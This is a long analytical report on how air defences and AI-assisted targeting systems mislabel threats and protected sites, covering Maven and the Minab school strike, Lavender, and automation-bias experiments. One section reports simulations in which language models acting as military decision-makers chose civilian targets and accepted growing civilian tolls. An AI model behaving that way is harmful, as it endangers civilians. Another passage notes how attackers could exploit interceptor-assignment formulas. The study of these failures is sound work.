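Such failures may account for a small share of the drones that get through. By October 2024, 221 of about 1,200 drones fired at Israel had got through, and the published findings cover only a handful of them. In ABC News' *Israel faces a fierce and evasive foe in Hezbollah's drones*, an Israeli official said drones are hard to detect at all because they fly low and slowly, contain plastic parts and can pass for birds.

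The clearest recent case of a failure to detect is Port Shuaiba, where an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers on 1 March 2026. According to the Army's report, as described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), no radar or other defence detected the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had left their bunkers after an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. An all-clear can only mean that no known threat remains, so its reliability depends on what the sensors can detect. At Ben Gurion Airport, by contrast, the defenders detected the missile and fired at it, and Ynet's *Houthi missile hit near Ben Gurion Airport due to 'technical issue'* attributes the failure to the interceptor.

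### Too many attackers for the interceptors

A defence can also label every attacker correctly and still let some through because it is short of interceptors. Suppose the base in the earlier examples has six interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting, and faces one missile with a score of 0.57 and three drones with scores of 0.12 each. The assignment formula sends three interceptors at the missile and one at each drone, so on average 0.9 drones get through.

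Suppose two more missiles arrive with the same score. A second shot at a missile is worth 0.120 and a first shot at a drone 0.084, so all six interceptors go to the missiles and all three drones get through. The drones' scores haven't changed, and by the formula this is the right decision, but it leaves an expected surviving value of 0.51, compared with 0.62 if the base fired one interceptor at each target. An attacker who can guess the formula can exploit it by sending high-scoring missiles, or convincing decoys, along with cheap drones.

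The result also depends heavily on the lethality value the designers gave a drone, 0.4 in this example. A drone that hits sleeping quarters can kill more people than a missile that hits an empty runway.

None of the inquiries above found that a defence had knowingly left a hostile track alone to save interceptors, though some of the attacks were very large. ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* quotes the Army as citing "hundreds" of Iranian ballistic missiles and "thousands" of drones. A system may make such a choice without anyone considering the particular track. After interceptions failed over the Israeli towns of Arad and Dimona, All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) reported that the choice of interceptor system is largely automated, under a policy the air force sets.

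Defenders can run out of attention before they run out of interceptors. The Tower 22 crew had only one other aircraft to watch, and soldiers said that watching it land might have distracted them. The defenders at Tel Aviv and Ramon were dealing with other drones or threats at about the same time, but the published findings don't establish that this caused the errors.

### Rockets that a defence ignores on purpose

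Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, lets some of them through by design. Its radar tracks each rocket, and its software predicts where it will land. If that is outside a built-up area, the system need not fire (Shapir, *Lessons from the Iron Dome*, 2013). The purpose is to save interceptors, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. Such a rocket is hostile, but it ranks below anything that would hit a town.

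The prediction works because an unguided rocket follows a fixed arc once its motor burns out. Ignoring air resistance, its range is

range = speed² × sin(2 × launch angle) ÷ *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1 per cent in measuring it shifts the predicted landing point by about 2 per cent of the range, or 400 metres for a rocket that flies 20 km. A rocket that the software expects to land 300 metres outside a village could therefore hit it. Designers can add a margin around each protected area, which uses more interceptors, or wait for better radar data, which uses up time. The method does not work for a drone that can turn.

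The result also depends on how the map classifies the land. In May 2021 rockets fell on Bedouin villages in the Negev desert that the Israeli state does not recognise. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel's *Rocket impact in the unrecognized Bedouin villages* (2021) says that Iron Dome did not intercept them because maps class the villages as "open areas". If so, the system would have ignored a rocket heading for people's homes even if every radar measurement was right.

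In 2014, Israel's High Court rejected a petition for immediate protection a day after a rocket killed a Bedouin man. The judges believed that the rocket defence system ignored whether a village appeared on a map, but they had no data on how it worked, according to The Jewish Press (2014). *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages*, by Ben Solomon and Bob, reports that they accepted limited resources and a lower threat level as the reasons for the lack of protection. The Negev Coexistence Forum (2023) reports that by November 2023 officials were saying the defended area covered the whole region. It also counted seven Bedouin residents, six of them children, killed by direct hits in the war that had begun that October. Those deaths don't show whether the system ranked the rockets too low, because a rocket can also get through when the system fires and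 misses.

### From the Stark to the Vincennes

Losses like these push commanders to act on weaker evidence. After the attack on the Stark, they knew that 37 sailors had died because the crew held back, but they could not count the aircraft that the same restraint had spared, since those flights had ended normally.

The Israeli changes after Binyamina and Yavne mainly meant more sirens. After the attack on the Stark, the United States changed its rules on when to fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the revision in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The new rules clarified commanders' authority to act against "hostile intent", and commanders were told they did not have to wait to be shot at.

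The old rules already allowed this. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and Sharp judged them sufficient for the Stark to defend itself. The crew had failed to notice the danger, so the revision mostly changed what captains thought their superiors expected of them.

Just over a year after the Stark, the Vincennes shot down an airliner in the same waters.

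| | Stark, 1987 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching aircraft | Iraqi fighter | Iranian airliner |
| The crew's first assumption | It would fly past | "Unidentified assumed hostile" |
| Radio warnings | None until the jet had fired | Several before the ship fired |
| Distance at the first launch | 22.5 nautical miles, by the jet | About 10 nautical miles, by the ship |
| People killed | 37 | 290 |

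Unlike the Stark's crew, who wanted evidence that the jet was dangerous, the Vincennes' crew wanted evidence that the airliner was harmless. Crowe wrote that the Vincennes' captain had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and that "the proof never came". He thought the false F-14 report had probably made little difference, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft on that course the same way. The captain let the airliner come much closer than the Mirage had been when it fired at the Stark, so anyone guided by that attack would have had reason to shoot even sooner.

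The comparison does not prove that the new rules caused the second disaster. A captain who believed that an F-14 was diving at his ship could have fired under the old rules. The Vincennes was also in a gun battle, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The attack on the Stark was not the only reason for looser rules. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, President Reagan allowed American ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships after fighting with Iran in April 1988. That change may have done as much to bring American ships into fights with Iranian gunboats.

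## How do protected sites end up on AI-assisted target lists?

A ship's crew may have seconds to judge an aircraft, but staffs who plan strikes on buildings work from lists that analysts have built up over months or years. Software now helps to assemble and rank these lists. The typical error is a wrong label on an object near the top of the list, the same error that killed the Tornado's crew. Although a building should be easier to check than a jet because it stays in one place, a barracks can become a school without any signal reaching the force that still lists it as a barracks.

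### From database record to approved target

In the US armed forces, a ground target often starts as a database record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps records of thousands of possible enemy locations, each with an identifying number and an agency responsible for updating it, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Specialists mark a building as a possible target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. The record may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike, a former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

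Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes six phases of targeting in US doctrine. The commander sets objectives, and the staff develop and prioritise targets, then work out which weapons could deal with them. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. The main check on a target's status comes in the second phase, when the staff must use current data from every available source to confirm that the object is a lawful military target now. They may not simply accept the label in the database. Military lawyers review the target, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it.

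Several checks on a target give less protection than they seem to if they all rely on the same record. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander investigated separately and each caught four out of five wrong targets, only 1 wrong target in 125 would get past all three. But if they all rely on one out-of-date record, they can all make the same mistake, and the second and third approvals add almost no protection.

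Records also become less accurate with age. If one building in 200 in a target database changes from military to civilian use each year, about 5 per cent of the records will be wrong after ten years. A list of 1,000 targets with records that old would include about 49 civilian buildings. Ranking the list would not reveal them, because the ranking uses the old labels.

### No-strike and restricted lists

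Two other lists are meant to stop or limit an attack. The no-strike list contains protected places, and the restricted list contains lawful targets that a force may attack only under certain conditions, such as with a particular weapon or a senior commander's permission.

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) set out Pentagon policy on the no-strike process. Under a later version (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), staff identify a protected place, describe it and nominate it for the no-strike list. They then verify the list, have it approved and distribute it. The later version also includes a procedure for changing a place's status.

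A no-strike list works only if someone notices that a place is protected. If a clinic opens in a former barracks and nobody nominates it for the list, comparing the target list with the no-strike list will show no conflict. The no-strike list is a firm rule, but like a rule that protects only tracks labelled "friend", it misses anything that should be protected but hasn't been identified.

The lists can also go out of date. In March 2026, AP reported that a Pentagon office was discussing how to update old no-strike lists (Madhani, Frankel and colleagues, 2026, *Clarification*).

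The law of war requires more than comparing lists. As Human Rights Watch (2026) points out, a force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. If there is doubt about whether a school is in military use, the law presumes that it is civilian, but this helps only if the attacking force knows the building is a school.

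### What Maven does, and how well

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the main software that US commanders use for this work. It combines more than 150 streams of surveillance, sensor, intelligence and other data into one picture of an operation. Before the war with Iran began in February 2026, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post. Palantir's software can also recommend weapons based on stocks and how well each weapon has worked against similar targets, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. Maven therefore does for buildings roughly what threat evaluation and weapon-target assignment do for aircraft, although people approve the strikes.

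The US version includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

The best-documented effect is speed. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, cites officials who say Maven cut much of the staff work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. The total had reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

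Public measurements of accuracy are few and old. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers in one US Army corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. She also reported that an operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

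Newer versions have probably improved on 60 per cent, but recognising a tank is a different task from working out what a building is used for. Software could identify every school in a set of satellite images, and the target list would still be wrong if nobody checked the results against the database. There appears to be no public figure for how many of Maven's suggested targets in Iran were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't check the effects of its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

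### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Early Iranian reports put the death toll at 168 or higher. The local prosecutor later revised it to 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and has identified 123 children among them.

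The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its building had once been part of the base. Press accounts, most of them from unnamed officials, give this history:

- Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.
- In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that had no link to the main targeting database.
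- Before the war, the targeting databases carried alerts that some Iranian records were old and needed checking. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
- The DIA's record still labelled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command worked out the missiles' coordinates from it.

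The order in which analysts updated the records also mattered. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that they started with mobile and higher-threat sites, so fixed buildings like the school went largely unchecked. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but it ignores how much harm an outdated record can do. If a launcher has left, the attacker may only waste a missile, but if a barracks has become a school, the strike can kill children. If analysts had ranked the records by how much harm an error could do, a ten-year-old record of a building in a town would have been near the top.

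The war plan's priorities made this worse. The New York Times reports that the DIA had long concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China, and had given Iran's navy less attention. When war came, the Revolutionary Guards' navy was high on Central Command's list. Records that had received relatively little attention therefore became a high priority, and Maven included the school, still labelled as a naval facility, among its recommended targets for the first day.

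It is unclear whether anyone rechecked the building in the years before the strike. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, writes in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns. If so, somebody may have renewed the record without looking at recent images. The 2019 note never reached the official database, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

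Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon staff whose job was to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The team did not review the school, partly because commanders had chosen not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it isn't certain that one would have raised doubts about this site.

#### What officials have confirmed

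By June the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars, and it had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, described the school as being on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (the IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guards) in the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Even if he is right about the base, being next to a lawful target does not by itself make the school one. Cooper also says that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

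The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead the inquiry, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Cohen reports that Central Command received the general's findings in April, but that by early July nobody had ordered the full review of intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

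#### Was the software at fault?

In March, officials told The New York Times that they considered the error a familiar human one, unlikely to have been caused by new technology. By September, officials involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

Both accounts can be true. Analysts gave the building its label long before the war, when it was part of the base, so Maven did not create the error. But if staff thought the software was checking the age of the records, they had less reason to check it themselves. Just Security's article raises the possibility that a tool like Maven gave an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

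Palantir denies that its software caused the strike and says nobody has produced evidence that it did. The company also says it is not responsible for the quality of the intelligence or for spotting gaps in it. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that the check was feasible earlier, but not that anyone had asked Palantir for it.

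Claude's role is even less clear. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Washington Post quotes a former senior official who would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since US planning for a war with Iran goes back decades.

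In 1999, before any of this software existed, the CIA made a similar error. Working from old maps, it mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people. The Minab strike followed much of this pattern, so removing the AI would not have fixed the records. But faster planning makes it less likely that anyone will recheck old records before a strike.

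A simple automatic check might have helped, because the school had been online for years and its playground was visible in commercial satellite images. Bloomberg's report on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes experts' hopes for software that compares targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refers anomalies to a person. The check would miss protected sites that public maps don't show, and an enemy could add a false school to a map.

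#### Negligence or a war crime?

Just Security's analysis, written before most later disclosures, concluded that the failure to verify the target probably broke the law of war. It called a war-crimes conviction unlikely because a prosecutor would have to prove intent. A commander could be liable for ignoring clear information, but the analysis found no evidence at the time that anyone had specifically warned the commanders about the building.

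In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

The reported alerts strengthen the case against the commanders, but they warned only that records were old and didn't identify this building as a school. That case therefore depends largely on what an officer who sees such a warning must do before approving a target. The unpublished findings could show how many targets carried the same alert and whether anyone had time to check them.

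### Lavender, and people as entries in a list

Ranking people raises a further problem, because analysts have no equivalent of a fence or a playground to look for in a satellite image. The best-known case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) based *'Lavender'*, his investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

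According to Abraham, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of armed groups, such as who they were in contact with and how often they changed phones, and looked for them in everyone else. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

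The number of people on the list depended on where the army set the threshold. The following example applies the earlier bell curves, with average scores of 70 for militants and 30 for everyone else, to an invented area with 5,000 militants and 95,000 other men.

| Threshold | Militants on the list | Other men on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,262 | 41 | 3% |
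| 70 | 2,500 | 364 | 13% |
| 60 | 3,738 | 2,161 | 37% |
| 50 | 4,544 | 8,665 | 66% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 makes a man with a score of 65 a target, though nobody has learned anything new about him. The change adds about 3,000 men, three-fifths of whom are not militants. If commanders lower the threshold because they are running out of targets, the names they add will be the least reliable on the list.

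Abraham's sources said that a check of a sample had found the system correct about 90 per cent of the time. On a list of 37,000, that implies about 3,700 wrong names. The 90 per cent figure applies only to the threshold and the definition of a militant that the army used for the sample. One source said that when the definition was broader, the system started picking out police and civil defence workers. Broadening the definition has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, but it is harder to notice because the scores still run from 1 to 100.

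In a reply the Guardian published, the Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules.

The two accounts partly overlap, since a database can hold scores. They differ mainly on what the analysts did with its entries. Abraham's sources say they took part, but they are anonymous, and the army has not published records of how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected. A high rejection rate would support the army's account, while 20-second reviews would make independent examination implausible.

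### Language models as targeting advisers

Researchers have also begun to test whether language models choose lawful targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) as military decision-makers in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian deaths as a crisis went on, with the average expected toll per strike rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

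These models are old by late-2026 standards, and they were general-purpose versions without military training or a lawyer's review. The differences between them still matter, because a force that replaces one model with another may change how often its software suggests civilian targets.

Direct requests gave more reassuring results. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to do things that plainly break the law of war, and most of them refused. But a planner who trusted the Minab record would have asked for a plan to strike a naval facility, and a model with only that description would have no reason to refuse.

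Drinkall's simulation fixed in advance which targets were civilian, so it tested whether a model avoids them but not whether it notices a wrong label. A closer test would give a model a ten-year-old target record, recent satellite images and a school's website, and measure how often it objects. The test would also need records that are old but still correct, because users would soon learn to ignore a model that objected to every old record.

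## Can a human supervisor catch a wrong ranking in time?

A supervisor has only the seconds not needed to detect an object, classify it, prepare a weapon and fly the interceptor to its target. In those seconds, the supervisor has to notice that a label looks wrong, check it and act.

Few public sources give times for these steps. The most detailed figures for Patriot come from Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a presentation for an MIT course. He allows about 20 seconds to detect a missile launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to check the track, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. He gives the Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi missile, a flight time of three to four minutes.

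The table combines his figures with assumptions. For the ballistic missile, it assumes a flight of three and a half minutes, an interceptor that takes 20 seconds to reach the missile, and an interception at least 10 seconds before the missile would strike. For the other threats, it allows 15 seconds to detect and classify the threat and prepare the weapon. It also assumes that the ship has to stop a cruise missile at least 5 km away with an interceptor flying at 900 metres a second, and that a gun has to hit the drone at least 500 metres away.

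| Threat | First seen | Time until the defence must hit it | Equipment and interceptor flight | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | At launch | 200 s | 60 s | 140 s |
| Ballistic missile | 90 s before impact | 80 s | 60 s | 20 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 28 km | 77 s | 21 s | 56 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 700 m/s | 28 km | 33 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Attack drone, 55 m/s | 5 km | 82 s | 16 s | 66 s |
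| Attack drone, 55 m/s | 2 km | 27 s | 16 s | 11 s |

Because the Earth curves, a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until the missile is about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km away, however powerful the radar is.

With 11 to 20 seconds, a crew could make the quickest check in Bertuccelli's range but not a thorough one. The table also covers one object at a time. If four of the slower sea-skimming missiles arrive together, the supervisor has 14 seconds for each.

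Early warning makes the biggest difference to how much time a supervisor has. For the same ballistic missile, a supervisor has 140 seconds to check the ranking if another sensor reports the launch, but 20 if the battery first detects the missile 90 seconds before impact. A battery without a data link, like the one that shot down the British Tornado, therefore gives its supervisor less time as well as less information.

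### Approving each shot or stopping automatic ones

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for the Patriot system, semi-automatic and automatic. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but they have little time to do so when the interceptor flies for six seconds.

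These modes are adjacent steps on engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies to air defence. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts.

The practical difference between semi-automatic and automatic mode is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator spends 20 seconds on a radio call, a battery in semi-automatic mode may let a real attacker through because nobody approved the shot, while a battery in automatic mode may fire at a friendly jet because nobody stopped it.

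The modes also require different kinds of attention. A request for approval shows the operator which track to check, but after 30 correct requests the operator can easily approve the next one out of habit. To veto a shot, the operator has to find the wrong track among the right ones without a prompt, and be confident enough to overrule the computer.

The firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s, according to a contractor's engineer whom Hawley questioned. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning friendly jets. When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because crews didn't have time to carry out every step of a ballistic missile engagement by hand.

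Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

### Long watches and sudden decisions

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, described crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked Hawley's organisation how crews could be alert at the right moment.

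Research on attention suggests that a human supervisor would find it hard to catch a wrong ranking in time. Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Designers sometimes require a log to hold operators' attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking.

A person who has only been watching also needs time to work out what is going on. Hawley describes the crew's minute of panic as a scramble to understand the situation well enough to intervene. The time in the last column of the table above has to cover both the check and the effort to understand the situation.

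Training had made crews less likely to check the system's output. Earlier work by Hawley describes a Patriot culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills, and commanders took success in them as proof that a crew was ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly to give to crews with such limited training.

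Hawley's evidence comes from inquiry documents, interviews and watching crews train. He had two shootdowns to explain and no comparison group, so he can't say how much each cause contributed. His account is still more convincing than most explanations written after an accident, because he had set out the argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, and because similar errors recurred in a later test of new Patriot software. The unit trained for that test in 2005 and 2006. The test included a larger command post to help crews understand the situation, but mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent".

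By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and instructors taught crews to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote that courses were hardly any longer, that crews still left their posts before becoming really proficient, and that the old errors still appeared when a test departed from its script.

He sets three conditions for using such systems safely:

- Crews must accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it.
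- They need real expertise, built up through hard and unusual cases instead of drills.
- Developers must test the system with its operators early enough to change the design.

Hawley thinks that without such training, a supervised weapon is in practice fully automatic, even with a person at the console. He also doubts that training can fully solve the problem, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

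### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss something because the machine raised no alert. Most of the experimental evidence for military tasks concerns the first error.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest such experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Each person judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. Most people then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

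People with very little background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice picture right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

These figures measure how often people switched, not how often they made a mistake. Switching is the right response to good advice, and someone who is only guessing loses no accuracy by following advice that is right half the time.

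In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers behave differently. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
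| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the comparison group to follow bad advice, and the gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they didn't test this. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier. The comparison group also got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent.

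The last row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, or the rejection of good advice, is harder to interpret. It probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so if the full 44 per cent of trials were rejections, cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The study is therefore better evidence about how cadets respond to wrong advice than about whether they distrust right advice.

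People deferred much more in a harder task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire.

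When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before the advice to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. If they had been equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, it would have fallen to about 46 per cent, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

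This result differs from the cadets' partly because the participants had different evidence. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Participants who changed their answer to agree with the robot had been less sure of their first answer (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept theirs (66). Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to copy real military identification.

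A Patriot operator is in some ways closer to Holbrook's participants. The operator usually can't see the aircraft, only a symbol, a label and some numbers, most of them from the same system that may have made the mistake. Operators also often see the computer's label first, whereas people in all these experiments answered before hearing the advice, which probably made it easier to disagree. But trained crews know their task far better than volunteers who learned it a few minutes earlier.

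None of the three studies tested operators during a long, quiet watch. The cadets finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes, so their results are weak evidence of how well an operator would spot an error after six uneventful hours. Reliable equipment may make errors harder to spot. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that the more reliable an automated system is, the more damage it does when it fails.

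### Which remedies have measured effects?

One of the oldest proposals is to show the evidence behind a label. Liebhaber and Feher designed a window that opens beside a selected track on a warship's screen. It lists each cue with its value, and bars on either side show how much the cue raises or lowers the threat rating. For a track marked "high", an officer could see whether the rating rested on a radar emission or only on altitude. They based the design on interviews and experiments with experienced crews, but they hadn't measured whether it helped anyone catch a wrong label, and said it still needed usability testing.

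Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs make people check a recommendation for themselves, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A list of 18 cues with bars might be too much to read in 12 seconds.

Another option is to show more than one possible answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this outside the military, on 122 questions for which an AI model had low confidence. On the 46 questions the model got right, people who saw its top two answers did 17.4 percentage points better than unaided people. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. For jet C, showing "hostile" and "friend" together might make the crew hesitate, but this result gives little reason to expect that they would choose correctly.

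Telling people how far to trust a system changes what they do. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the AI adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Members of the public similar to the cadets barely reacted to the difference. In the full nine-country survey, the more favourable description raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points.

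This evidence concerns a general description of the system, not a confidence figure for each track. Such a description helps only if it is accurate. Patriot crews in 2003 believed that their system was well tested, but tests had revealed its labelling errors. A warning that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles might have changed the crews' behaviour and would have taken almost no effort.

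No study described here measured the effect of flagging every change of label or rank. At officers' request, Liebhaber and Feher's window includes a graph of how the threat rating has changed and a list of the numbers previously assigned to the track. The list would help with mix-ups like the one on the Vincennes. But Liebhaber and Feher left the details of both histories for later research.

Too many flags would probably do harm. If a screen has 40 tracks and each changes rank or label once every five minutes, the crew gets an alert every seven or eight seconds. Operators may silence such alerts, as one on the Stark did with a missile alarm that went off too easily. Flagging only tracks that lose the label "friend" would sharply reduce the number of alerts and keep the changes that matter most for unauthorized targets.

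#### Slower modes and better training

After the Tornado shootdown in the 2003 war, Patriot commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before a launch. This safeguard failed within two weeks. On 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire at once, and it shot down an F/A-18.

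This second look depended on everyone remembering how two settings on different equipment worked together. A pause built into the firing sequence, with a separate command to shoot, would have been harder to skip by accident.

The Air Force then went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriots were launched for the rest of that war. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley argues that it also effectively removed the batteries from combat, since permission would often arrive too late to stop a ballistic missile. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

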